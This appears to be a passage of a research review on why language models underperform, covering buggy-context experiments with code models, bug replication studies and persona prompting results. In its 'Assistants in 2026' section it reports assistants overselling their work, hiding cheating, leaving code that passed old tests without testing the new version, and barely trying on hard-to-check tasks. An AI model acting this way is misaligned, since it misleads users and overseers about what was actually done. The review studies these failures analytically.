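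The reply agreed that this sign needs assumptions about a model's internals. It proposed treating information that close to the answer as good enough, because a model that thought a little longer might well reach the answer. It also described a case that prompting and fine-tuning would miss. The part of a model that knows something might influence its plans but not its words, much as people act on knowledge they can't put into words. A researcher who asked such a model directly would wrongly conclude that it didn't know.

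Barnes suggested a way to test what a model knows without asking it. If the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in a line of code, along with its uncertainty, could be used to predict whether the line has a bug, then the model often "knows" about the bug. For the Codex case, this would be better evidence than a change of prompt because it would concern the same function the model had just got wrong. Joshi and colleagues found something similar when they read the correct results of equations from their small model's internal state while it gave false answers.

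### Assistants in 2026

Developers train current assistants to help people, so we can no longer excuse their underperformance by saying they were only predicting text. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that they are often not genuinely trying to do what they are supposed to do. The post is mostly about his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. He often gave them very difficult tasks with results that are hard to check and left them running for a long time without supervision. He says ordinary users will probably see fewer problems.

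Many of his complaints concern honesty. The models oversold their work, played down problems and sometimes cheated without making that clear. This is separate from underperformance, because a model could do its best and then exaggerate, or do half the work and admit it. He also observed three kinds of underperformance. The models often stopped before finishing large tasks, made careless choices, and seemed to barely try on work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. He thinks this last problem is related to the dishonesty but partly has separate causes.

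The unfinished tasks come closest to meeting the Codex definition. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. When he asked whether it had really made the change, it said it hadn't, so it had understood the request well enough to recognise that it had not carried it out.

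He got more complete work by giving the model a checklist, requiring a second copy to review the result, and blocking the model from stopping until it declared, sometimes falsely, that everything was finished. The model could evidently do more than it did by default, though some of the improvement came from the extra work of the reviewer and several rounds of correction. For Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the model spent too long on the steps.

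In another case, the models wrote a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the text of each question gave away one of the intermediate answers. A model showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw. The model seems to have already been able to find the flaw and needed only a short question to prompt it, and any user would have wanted to know about the problem.

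But asking a model about problems also encourages it to find some. Greenblatt mentions that he once asked for a review and the model kept asking where the supposed issue was, although there wasn't one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, someone who runs a security company said that models tend to report insubstantial problems when there is nothing to find. To measure how well a model can spot flaws, one would also have to ask the same question about sound work and count the false alarms, because a model that always finds a fault would otherwise look perceptive.

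The claim about conceptual work has the least support, and would with almost any evidence, because showing that a model underperforms requires showing that it can do better, and experts in these areas often disagree about what better work looks like. Greenblatt reports an impression that the models are bluffing, but nobody has compared the poor essay with a better one from the same model. He acknowledges that for many of his examples it is unclear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is ability.

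His explanation is that reinforcement learning gave the wrong incentives on tasks that graders couldn't check well. As one commenter in the LessWrong discussion explained, training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On a task that is hard to check, work that only looks successful earns the same reward as work that is successful, and it usually takes less effort. If this is right, the fault again lies in the training objective. Codex was trained to produce likely text, which isn't what the user wants when the file is buggy. Later assistants seem to have been trained to satisfy a grader, which may not give users what they want when the work is hard to check.

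Some people at AI companies describe the same models as well aligned. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic employee adapted from a document for colleagues, acknowledges "some issues" but calls most current models "pretty well aligned". In the LessWrong discussion, a company employee with a similar view didn't dispute Greenblatt's particular claims. He objected that the post left out the good news that current models don't scheme against their developers and generally admit their mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models admit mistakes when asked and that current ones are very unlikely to be scheming. He had already said in the post that he didn't see coherent hostile goals or intentional sabotage.

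They disagree more about how much the word "misaligned" should cover than about what the models do. People who worry mainly about hostile systems hear the word as an accusation that the evidence doesn't support. The Codex definition is stricter about good behaviour because it counts any avoidable shortfall, so an assistant that skips the hard part of a task is misaligned even if its aims are friendly. Another commenter thought that the complaints fall on the boundary between alignment and capabilities, and doubted that the distinction helps to decide where safety researchers should step in.

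The distinction still matters for forecasts. If models underperform because they lack skill, better models should solve the problem, but if the cause is misdirected training, they will solve it only where someone notices and changes the training. AI companies have good commercial reasons to fix failures that customers can see, and one commenter noted that Anthropic claimed improvements on many of these behaviours when it released Opus 4.7 soon afterwards. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear, on tasks as demanding for the models of that time as his were for the models he described. He thought it very likely that something similar would persist on work that even experts struggle to judge. A third commenter was more hopeful, arguing that much of this work is hard to check only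 at first. It is much easier to judge a strategic memo's advice six months later, and companies could train on that delayed result.

Context also plays a part in these failures. One commenter found that Claude's bad habits cluster around a mood of giving up and become less common when the prompt praises gradual progress and presents failed tests as useful information. This is one user's experience, but if it is right, a prompt can improve a current assistant's work without adding anything about the task. Greenblatt suspects that models also pick up on faults in earlier write-ups and messages and then behave worse. In a long project, other copies of the same model write much of that earlier text, so one copy's careless or misleading report becomes part of the next copy's context. The next copy may then do worse because it imitates the carelessness or because it believes the report.

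## Whether buggy context is imitated or merely confuses the model

Codex may have written worse code after buggy functions because it imitated them, or because they confused it too much to write good code. Chen and colleagues thought confusion unlikely, but their experiment couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The remedy depends on whether the model imitates buggy code or is confused by it. A model that imitates has to learn to write correct code whatever surrounds it, while a confused model has to get better at reading messy files. Larger models and more varied training data may help with the latter.

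### What each explanation predicts

If the model imitates buggy context, its new functions should look normal but contain new bugs like those a careless programmer would write. On problems it would have solved in a clean file, its internal state may still show signs of the right answer. The effect should also grow with model size, because larger models detect more of the bugs.

If buggy context merely confuses the model, its predictions should become less reliable in general. The model would spread its probability over more continuations and make all kinds of errors, including ones unrelated to the bugs in the context. Strange but correct code should do about as much harm as buggy code, and larger models should be less affected.

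How to interpret a failure also depends on where the bug is. In the Codex experiment, each buggy function was complete and solved a different problem, so the model could have ignored all three and written a correct fourth one. If the bug is instead inside the function that the model is completing, the finished program still contains it unless the model fixes it. A model can therefore fail this kind of test by not noticing the bug, which is neither imitation nor confusion.

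### Copying from an earlier function

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, ran a more extreme version of the test with an unrelated function. They gave HumanEval problems to Codex and CodeGen, a similar model from Salesforce. Above each problem they placed the name and description of another problem, followed by one useless line in place of a solution. They tried five such lines, including `pass` (do nothing) and `raise NotImplementedError` (stop with an error), which programmers usually write in functions they haven't finished.

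| Line in the earlier function | Problems Codex solved | Codex outputs containing the line |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier function | 32.9% | n/a |
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4% | 91.7% |
| `pass` | 3.0% | 92.7% |
| `assert False` | 3.3% | 92.7% |
| `return False` | 4.9% | 65.6% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6% | 62.2% |

On average, the line appeared in 81% of Codex's outputs, compared with 4.5% without the earlier function. Codex often wrote `return False` even when the new function's first line specified a return value other than true or false.

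A confused model would make many different mistakes, but Codex mostly made one, which was copying. The outputs in which it didn't copy also suggest imitation rather than confusion. With the "Hello world!" line, about 38% of outputs left the line out, and Codex solved 10.6% of all problems. If every correct program came from the outputs without the line, Codex solved about 28% of those, not far below its usual 33%. This is only a rough check, because the problems on which it didn't copy may have been unusual, but the odd function seems to have done little harm apart from the copying.

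However, a model can copy a faulty line without matching the quality of its context. A file whose first function is a placeholder is probably unfinished, so another placeholder is a likely continuation. Codex copied the three lines most like placeholders more often than the other two, and CodeGen's results follow the same order. Language models also tend to repeat text from their context, which could produce much the same result without any inference about the file. Neither mechanism easily explains Chen and colleagues' original finding, because their three functions had different bugs and solved different problems, so there was usually no faulty line that would fit the fourth.

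In Jones and Steinhardt's other relevant experiment, the earlier function was a failed attempt at the same problem. It began with the first few lines of a correct solution and then went wrong, for example by looping over the inputs and printing them. Below it, the researchers repeated the problem with the same opening lines and let the model finish. They compare the effect to anchoring, in which a person's estimate stays too close to a number mentioned beforehand.

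The failed attempt lowered accuracy for both models. In the first version, the faulty lines were a loop and a print statement. When the prompt included at least one correct opening line, Codex wrote the loop in 32% to 61% of its solutions and the print statement in 26% to 44%. It sometimes worked the faulty lines into a program that passed the tests. In a second version, the faulty lines joined the inputs as text and returned the result. Codex wrote that return statement in 26% to 46% of solutions, but copied the whole faulty function in only 7% to 12%. Renaming the earlier function made almost no difference.

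So Codex could combine part of the failed attempt with code of its own, which doesn't look like confusion. But it may not have been imitating a careless programmer either. A third possibility is that it used the failed attempt as information about what the user wanted. An earlier attempt at the same function is reasonable evidence of that, but a model that relies on it too much will pick up its errors.

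### A bug inside the function being completed

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, tested what happens when the bug is in the unfinished function itself. In one example, a function takes a list of deposits and withdrawals and reports whether the balance ever drops below zero. The correct version adds each amount to the balance, but the buggy prompt contains code that subtracts it, and the model has to write the rest.

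For their first dataset, buggy-HumanEval, the researchers replaced one operator in each correct solution with its opposite, such as plus with minus. They kept the change only if the program then failed a test, and cut the program off somewhere after the changed line. This gave 1,896 unfinished functions, each paired with a bug-free version of the same opening. For the second dataset, buggy-FixEval, they paired real programming contest entries that had been rejected with the same person's later accepted entries, and kept the first half of each.

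They tested two models from the CodeGen family and two from InCoder, another family of open code models. The table shows pass@1 on buggy-HumanEval.

| Model | Clean opening | Buggy opening | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

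On the contest programs, pass@1 fell from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3%. In both datasets, a buggy opening led to worse results than no opening.

These drops are far bigger than a few bad examples could plausibly cause, but they don't replicate the Codex finding. Part of the drop comes from how Dinh and colleagues built the dataset. They kept a bug only if it made the original ending fail, so a model that wrote the same good ending as before would fail too. When they read samples from the larger CodeGen model, they found roughly this pattern. In 90% of cases, the model's common completions stayed the same after the operator changed. They think the model either didn't detect such a small edit or fell back on the most common patterns in its training data.

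Imitation and confusion both require the model to react to the bug, so these cases are evidence for neither. If anything, they show the model writing competent code for the program as it was before the bug.

In the remaining failures, the model changed its output but did not work around the bug. Workarounds were difficult because the model could only add to the program, not edit it. In the bank balance example, a program that subtracts every amount can still give the right answer if it checks whether the balance has risen above zero. Hardly any programmer would write that instead of changing the minus to a plus, so a model trained to predict ordinary code is unlikely to produce it, even if it can solve the problem without the bug. The models did sometimes succeed. For example, the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model restructured the rest of a loop to adapt to an "is equal to" that should have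 been "is not equal to".

The results also show that a larger model can handle buggy code slightly better than a smaller one even when the gap between its clean and buggy scores is wider. For CodeGen, the gap widened from 42 points in the small model to 52 in the larger one, but the larger model solved more problems with the buggy opening and kept a larger share of its clean score, 5.6% against 1.6%. The InCoder models show the same pattern. The growing gap among the Codex models is therefore not enough to rule out confusion. It would be stronger evidence for imitation if larger models also kept a smaller share of their clean scores.

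### Signs that a model can tell the difference

Dinh and colleagues tried to repair the buggy openings automatically, and one of their methods tests whether a model's probabilities reveal the bug. For each token in the opening, they subtracted the probability of the actual token from that of the most likely token. A large difference means the actual token was unexpected. They marked the line with the largest differences as the probable bug, had InCoder rewrite it, and let the original model finish the function.

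On buggy-HumanEval, this raised the larger CodeGen model's pass@1 from 3.1% to 24.9%. The probabilities therefore contained information about the bug, even though the model rarely used it in ordinary completion. Beth Barnes had suggested in 2021 that such a signal would be evidence that a model often "knows" about a bug. But the method also rewrote lines that were fine, which lowered pass@1 on clean openings from 54.9% to 49.6%. On the contest programs it reached only 7.2%, less than the 8.6% the model got with the partial solution deleted. A flipped operator is probably much easier to detect than a real programmer's mistake.

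Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tested models for the same kind of knowledge on 16,899 real bugs from open-source Java projects, each paired with the line that later fixed it. They gave each model the code before the faulty line and compared the probabilities it assigned to the buggy and fixed versions. They also had each model write the line five times. The models included three sizes of StarCoder2, an open family with published training data.

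The models wrote the buggy line much more often than the fixed one, yet they gave the fixed line better scores on some measures. One of these measures uses only the least expected token in a line, which makes sense because a bug is often a single wrong name or number. On that measure, the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model scored the fix better in 68% to 78% of pairs, depending on which versions had been in its training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug.

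That goes further than the results allow, because only two of their seven measures favoured the fix throughout. Perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the tokens in a line, is closer to what determines the model's output. By that measure, StarCoder2 preferred the fix in 62% of pairs when only the fixed version had been in its training data, but in 44% when only the buggy version had been. (For one of the other models, Mellum-4B, the reported perplexity results contradict those for the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The two are mathematically equivalent, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.)

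Line length could also explain part of the mismatch. A line's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer lines tend to be less likely. Suppose a buggy line has 8 tokens with a probability of 0.80 each, and the fixed line has 12 tokens with a probability of 0.84 each. The fix scores higher per token, but the model will write the bug with probability 0.80⁸, or about 17%, and the fix with probability 0.84¹², or about 12%. In this benchmark, the fixes were slightly longer on average. A model can therefore write the bug more often and still score the fix higher per token, even if it is not suppressing knowledge of the fix.

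The choice of bugs also matters, because every example comes from a place where a real programmer wrote the wrong line and the mistake stayed in the code until someone fixed it. A model that predicts programmers well should be likely to repeat these mistakes. The researchers similarly note that the bugs may look natural to a model trained on human code. They also counted only exact matches, so a correct line that differed from the historical fix in a variable name received no credit.

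The code before each line came from the project as it was, and the researchers didn't vary its quality. So the study shows that models make common human mistakes in ordinary files, as training by prediction would suggest, but not that bad files make the problem worse. The 3-, 7- and 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 models behaved almost identically.

### Bugs recalled from the training data

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also searched StarCoder2's training data for both the buggy and the fixed version of each line. Neither version appeared for 67% of the pairs, only the fix appeared for 14%, and only the bug for 7%. The models were most likely to write the buggy line when only that version was in the training data, while having only the fix there helped very little. So some of the bugs that models write are specific lines from their training data, and a prompt containing the start of a familiar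 file can lead the models to reproduce them.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, found what looks like a stronger version of this in assistants, including GPT-4o. They gave seven models the code up to the faulty line for each of 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java defects. They couldn't run the code, so they scored the first line each model wrote by how closely its text matched the historical bug and its fix.

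On average, each model wrote 151 lines that were closer to the fix and 149 that were closer to the bug. GPT-4o reproduced the historical bug exactly in 152 cases, or 83% of its lines that were counted as buggy. The researchers report that 44% of all the models' bugs were exact copies, although their counts give about 40%. They also tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which matched the bug exactly 65 times and the fix 76 times, so long reasoning before an answer didn't remove the problem.

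The even split between correct and buggy lines is roughly what we would expect from a model that didn't know which version was right, so it is not especially alarming. A bug and its fix usually differ by only a few characters, so a line that resembles one will also resemble the other.

The comparison with ordinary code has a related weakness. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4 matched the correct line exactly in 29.9% of ordinary cases but only 12.3% of bug-prone ones. Bug-prone code had two versions to match instead of one, and a match with the buggy version counted as an error. If one counts lines that resembled either version, GPT-4 succeeded 60% of the time on bug-prone code and 61% on ordinary code, so it predicted what people had written about equally well in both cases. Reproducing bugs is still a problem for a user who wants correct code, but GPT-4 scored lower on bug-prone code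 because the same behaviour was judged against a different standard.

Recall of training data best explains GPT-4o's exact copies. Defects4J is old and widely used, and its projects are public. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with ConDefects, a set of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023 that models were less likely to have seen. GPT-4o reproduced the historical bug in 6% of cases, down from 28% on Defects4J, and the exact fix in 11%, also down from 28%. The researchers emphasise that it still wrote correct and buggy lines about equally often. But if GPT-4o copied bugs because the surrounding code made it write carelessly, it should have made just as many exact copies on the newer bugs.

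This kind of recall does not depend on the quality of the prompt, and the lines above a Defects4J bug are often good code. Any study of buggy context that uses well-known files therefore has to check that the model isn't completing a memorized file. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this risk by writing their own problems and bugs.

### Newer assistants and cues about the user

Post-training could weaken the effect of buggy context, because RLVR rewards an assistant for code that passes the tests, whatever the rest of the file looks like. But an assistant trained only on clean files might still learn to match the code around it.

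Unlike Codex, coding agents can read and edit files and run programs. They can repair the earlier code, so the impossible endings in Dinh and colleagues' test shouldn't arise. They can also run the project's tests, which catch many bugs whatever their cause. If an agent still imitates the surrounding code, the effect should be most visible in problems the tests don't cover, such as unhandled edge cases, security holes and duplicated code. But an agent reads far more context than three short functions, and in a long task much of that context is code it wrote earlier.

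If a model writes to the standard that its context suggests, as the matching view holds, information about the user might also change that standard. A later paper, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested this on two current reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Both were given 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contest questions. Each prompt described the developer whom the model was helping, except for a neutral prompt with no description. The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders, and one or seven years of experience. The problems were purely technical, so the descriptions were irrelevant to the solutions.

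Before the main experiment, the researchers tried five prompt wordings and kept the one that made the models refer most often to the user's background. The effects may therefore be larger than in ordinary use.

Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and between 0.2 and 3.6 percentage points fewer with each of the 18 descriptions. Only the largest drop, for a non-binary Indian developer with one year of experience, remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making 18 comparisons. The fact that all 18 scores fell is not decisive, because every description was compared with the same single run of the neutral prompt. If that run was slightly lucky, every description would look slightly worse than it is.

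GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern. It solved 36.7% of the problems with the neutral prompt and between 3.4 and 5.7 points more with each description. This probably has little to do with the user and more to do with the model running out of space before finishing its answer, which happened on 275 problems with the neutral prompt but on only 177 to 228 with the descriptions. On average, a description reduced the number of unfinished answers by about 70, which is more than the average gain of under 50 correct answers.

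Comparing the descriptions with each other avoids both problems with the neutral prompt. Nine pairs of descriptions differ only in experience. Gemini solved more problems for the senior developer in eight of the nine pairs, with an average difference of 1.1 points. GPT-OSS-120B did so in seven, with an average difference of 0.6 points, but it also left about six more answers unfinished for each junior developer, enough to account for that difference. Both differences are in the direction the matching view predicts, but even Gemini's is only about 11 problems out of 1,055.

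Gemini's code changed more in form than in correctness. Its score on a maintainability index, which is based on a program's length and complexity, fell from 75.6 with the neutral prompt to 65.8–70.1 for junior developers and 71.4–73.5 for senior ones. GPT-OSS-120B's score did not change significantly. Some of the drop may come from added text, since Gemini's answers often greeted users or explained the code in the users' own language, and the researchers acknowledge that such text could distort the index. Gemini may also have adapted its answers to beginners, and a longer program with more explanation isn't necessarily worse for someone with one year of experience.

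In models from 2025, an irrelevant cue about the user's skill had at most a small effect on whether the code worked. This result doesn't show how buggy files affect the same models. A sentence about the user is much weaker evidence of what code is expected than three faulty functions are, and these models learned in post-training to treat the user and the author of the code as different people.

### An experiment that could decide

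A test could separate imitation from confusion by varying the quality of the earlier functions while keeping them equally predictable to the model, as measured by perplexity. A researcher could give correct functions unusual names, awkward layout or rare but valid methods until their perplexity matched that of the buggy ones. A third set could follow each buggy function with a corrected version, so that the bugs stayed in the context but the file looked like the work of a careful author.

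| Earlier functions | If the model imitates | If the model is confused |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | More bugs, similar in kind to those shown | More failures of every kind |
| Correct but equally surprising | About as good as after ordinary code | About as bad as after buggy code |
| Buggy, then corrected | About as good as after ordinary code | Still worse than after ordinary code |

The new problems would have to be original, to rule out recall, and unrelated to the earlier functions, to rule out the kind of copying that Jones and Steinhardt found. The researcher should also sort the new bugs by type. If a model that had seen three off-by-one errors made more off-by-one errors but no more bugs of any other type, confusion would be a poor explanation.

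The test should also examine the model's internal state, because output probabilities can't show what information the model has if imitation has already changed them. One could train a classifier on clean files to tell from that state whether a function the model has just written is correct. If the classifier still recognised the model's bugs after a buggy prompt, the model would probably have had the information to avoid them. Joshi and colleagues found something like this in a small network trained on equations, but a function takes many steps to write and its correctness may be much harder to read from the model's internal state.

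For recent models, the experiment would need to be large because the effects may be small, and it would need harder problems than HumanEval's. Gemini's results on the same problems changed, for better or worse, in about 11% of cases between the neutral prompt and the description that did worst. At that rate, reliably detecting a two-point difference between two kinds of context would take roughly 2,200 problems, or fewer with several attempts at each.

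An equivalent experiment for coding agents would use two copies of a project that behave identically and pass the same tests, one tidy and one full of hidden faults in code that the new task doesn't use. The agent would add the same feature to each, and the researcher would check the results with tests the agent couldn't run. The researcher would then ask the agent to review its own code and equally good code from the tidy project, to see whether it could recognise the bugs it had just written.

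## Why persona studies disagree

An expert persona states a standard of work but, unlike buggy functions in a prompt, gives the model no example of one. Researchers have tested expert personas many times and found large gains, large losses and no effect, sometimes on the same benchmark.

Persona studies disagree partly because of how they were designed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen covered only OpenAI models, often without naming the version, and some had no control condition without a persona. Models, tasks and training methods also differ in ways that change a persona's effect.

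### A claim of expertise is weak evidence

On the matching view, a persona matters because it is evidence about who is writing. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often skilled authors call themselves experts than unskilled ones do. In ordinary writing the difference is probably small, because many mediocre programmers call themselves experts and many excellent ones don't.

The earlier illustration can put a number on this. It had 70% careful authors, with bugs in 10% of their functions, and 30% careless ones, with bugs in 60%. Suppose careful authors are 1.5 times as likely to claim expertise. Then

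- odds that the author is careful = (0.7 / 0.3) × 1.5 = 3.5
- P(careful) = 3.5 / 4.5 ≈ 0.78
- P(bug | claim) = 0.78 × 0.10 + 0.22 × 0.60 ≈ 0.21

The claim lowers the chance of a bug by only four points, from 25% to 21%. A single clean function lowers it to 18%, and three clean functions lower it to 12%. The factor of 1.5 is made up, but even if careful authors were three times as likely to claim expertise, the chance would still be 16%.

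A persona may be much better evidence about how a text will sound than about whether it will be accurate. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes an experiment on how surprising text written in a particular role is to a model. With an ordinary prompt, the surprise starts high and falls as the model reads on, but it is low from the start if the prompt includes the matching persona. The paper speculates that the model begins by expecting the Assistant character and shifts towards the role as evidence accumulates. A persona prompt can therefore be enough for a model to predict a character's manner, but this doesn't mean that the model can answer questions as accurately as the character would.

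*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly describes each worked example as shifting the model's belief in a hidden concept, such as a persona. The researchers predict that behaviour will change suddenly once there are enough examples. If skill changes in the same way, one sentence about expertise may be far too little to improve a model's work.

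For modern assistants, a persona can also serve as a request for good work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven recent models that they were either "world-class" or "skilled" at a writing task. A panel of language models that weren't told which prompt produced which text preferred the "world-class" version in 61.2% of pairs, excluding ties. The figure was 74.4% for essays but 54.4% for translations, within the margin of error of an even split.

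In a separate comparison, Zhou and Ackerman added a plain appeal about how much good performance mattered, and the version with the appeal won 76.8% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because "skilled" is already a flattering description. Still, the models clearly responded to a request that mentioned no expertise. The appeal also made the texts longer, by about 66 words for reports on technical incidents, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. There was no answer key, so some of both gains may come from style.

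### Longer working

Kong and colleagues concluded that role-play helps mainly by getting a model to write out its reasoning. Later results with GPT-4 fit that explanation. In *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the same twelve benchmarks that Kong and colleagues used. For each question, the model chose a suitable role, then answered with a prompt that included "You are a" followed by that role. The researchers compared these answers with the model's answers to the plain question.

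On the task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-4's score rose from 19.8% to 92.8%. Llama 3, a far weaker model, scored 86.4% on the plain question. GPT-4 must already have been able to do the task, and a job title could not have taught it to pick out letters. It probably answered the plain question without writing any steps, as ChatGPT did in Kong and colleagues' study.

The last-letters task can make personas look much more useful than they are. GPT-4's average on the six non-arithmetic benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 77.1%, but that task accounts for about 12 of those 16 points. Without it, the average gain is about 4 points. Studies will find large benefits if they include several tasks like this and few if they use ordinary multiple-choice questions.

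### Harm is easier to produce than help

Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that one should first decide what effects a persona ought to have. They set three standards:

- **Expertise advantage.** A persona with relevant expertise should do at least as well as no persona. The measure is accuracy with the expert persona minus accuracy without one, and it should not be negative.
- **Robustness.** An irrelevant detail, such as a name or favourite colour, should make no difference. The measure is the change in accuracy for the worst of a group of irrelevant personas, and it should be zero.
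- **Fidelity.** Relevant details should have the effect one would expect, so a graduate should beat someone who left school early. The measure is a rank correlation between the expected order of the personas and the order of their scores. It runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

The study tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks, using 21,575 questions with known answers. Expert personas met the first standard, causing no significant loss of accuracy, on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. But this includes tasks where the persona had no significant effect. Even in one of the best cases, Llama-3.1-70B playing an expert in a fairly specific field, accuracy improved significantly on only 37% of tasks. Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22% of tasks when it played an expert in a very narrow field, and improved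 on 11%.

For the narrow experts, another model read each question and named a suitable speciality, such as Minoan civilization or the properties of the ceiling function. A label like that can also tell the answering model what the question is about, an advantage the broad experts lacked. Over all models and tasks, the more specific of these tailored experts gave significant gains, while broad experts and fixed ones, such as "an expert in biology", did not. Each extra level of specialization added about 0.8 percentage points, each level of education 0.7, and each step closer to the right field 0.2.

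Irrelevant details lowered accuracy by more than these small gains raised it. The prompts gave the model one of twelve names or six favourite colours. The worst name or colour changed accuracy significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points.

Choosing the worst of several personas exaggerates the harm, just as choosing the best exaggerates the benefit. If names had no effect and each had a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop by luck, twelve independent tests would produce at least one drop on about 26% of tasks, and six tests of colours would do so on 14%. So the lowest figures in the study could be mostly luck, but 59% could not. A regression across all the models and tasks also found significant drops for names and colours. On 3% to 14% of tasks, even the worst irrelevant persona beat the plain question, so an unexplained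 gain from an expert persona may have nothing to do with expertise.

The models were told that irrelevant details shouldn't affect their work, or were asked to answer without a persona and then revise the answer with one. Both methods made the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, more robust but lowered the accuracy of smaller ones.

Personas that describe low skill do harm more predictably. Suppose careless programmers are ten times as likely as careful ones to call themselves beginners, because people have little reason to understate their ability. The table gives the resulting chance of a bug, using the same bug rates as before. The second row starts with 95% careful authors, to roughly represent an assistant that post-training has already pushed towards good work.

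| Careful authors at the start | No statement | "I am an expert" | "I am a beginner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 21% | 51% |
| 95% | 12.5% | 11.7% | 27% |

A persona can harm the better model's code much more than it can improve it. An expert persona prevents less than one bug per hundred functions, while an inexperienced one adds about fifteen.

*PerMix-RLVR*, a 2026 paper on verifiable rewards, tested models with 16 personas on 500 competition mathematics problems, five times per persona. Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.8% as a mathematics expert and 72.6% as either a PhD graduate or a carpenter. It scored 70.8% as a kindergartener and 67.5% with a persona described as dumb. Most of the personas made practically no difference, and the only clear change was a drop in accuracy.

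### Gains and losses that nearly cancel

Kim and colleagues report that role-play made Llama 3 worse on seven of twelve benchmarks. But its average score rose by about 0.3 points, because the five gains were mostly larger than the seven losses. The same data could therefore support the conclusion that personas usually hurt performance or that they help a little on average.

In their comparison of individual answers on the 254 AQuA problems, the persona corrected 40 answers that were wrong without it and spoiled 35 that were right, for a net gain of five problems, or 2 points. If a persona only changed answers at random, a net change of around nine problems in either direction would be typical when 75 answers change. Two careful studies could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions from a test of this size.

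Kim and colleagues built a system that exploits this instability by answering each question with and without a role, then asking a model to choose the better answer. This judge compares the answers in both orders, to guard against favoring whichever comes first, and repeats until its choices agree, up to five times. With GPT-4, the system scored about 10 points higher than the plain question on average over the twelve benchmarks, but only 1.5 points higher than the role prompt alone.

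The system also beat a majority vote over several answers to the same prompt on the two benchmarks where the researchers compared them. On AQuA, GPT-4 scored 76.9% with the system, 73.2% with majority voting with the role prompt and 70.9% with majority voting with the plain question. This supports making two different attempts at a problem, but it doesn't show that the role supplied any knowledge, and the system took about four model calls per question.

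### The same persona on different models

Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, gave the same personas to three models and got a different result from each. The models had to label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech while playing people with particular characteristics, such as a 15-year-old or a person with right-wing views. GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed, Mistral-Medium did better with most personas, and Qwen3-32B did worse with all of them. Researchers who tested only one of these models could have concluded that personas do nothing, help or hurt, depending on which one they chose.

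The gains also may not reflect better judgement. All three models rated posts as more harmful than the human annotators did, and the personas with the best scores tended to be the ones that reduced this bias. A persona that lowers a model's harm ratings will improve its scores if those ratings were too high, but would worsen them if the ratings were too low.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, created personas by adjusting neurons in the model instead of wording a prompt. For each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), they found neurons that were more active in text showing either a lot of the trait or very little of it. They then strengthened or suppressed those neurons while the model worked, without changing its weights.

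One study tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, turning each of five personality traits up or down. All ten settings raised the average score on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys precise instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. All ten lowered the average score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Low extraversion lowered it the most, by 39.5 points from an average of about 62%.

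The researchers conclude that a persona's effects depend on the task. But if turning a trait up and turning it down both change a score in the same direction, the trait can't be the main cause. Interfering with the neurons probably has a general effect that happens to help with one kind of test and damage reasoning. The large reasoning losses suggest that part of this effect was disruption, though some settings did more harm than others.

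Chen, Wang and colleagues also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5. The effects on reasoning and arithmetic peaked at 7 billion parameters and nearly shrank to noise at 14 billion, while instruction-following stayed sensitive at every size. They suggest that larger models reason more stably. The rise up to 7 billion has a simpler explanation, because the smallest model scored only 11.7% on BBH and its score had little room to fall. The fall at 14 billion is more interesting, but it was seen in only one model.

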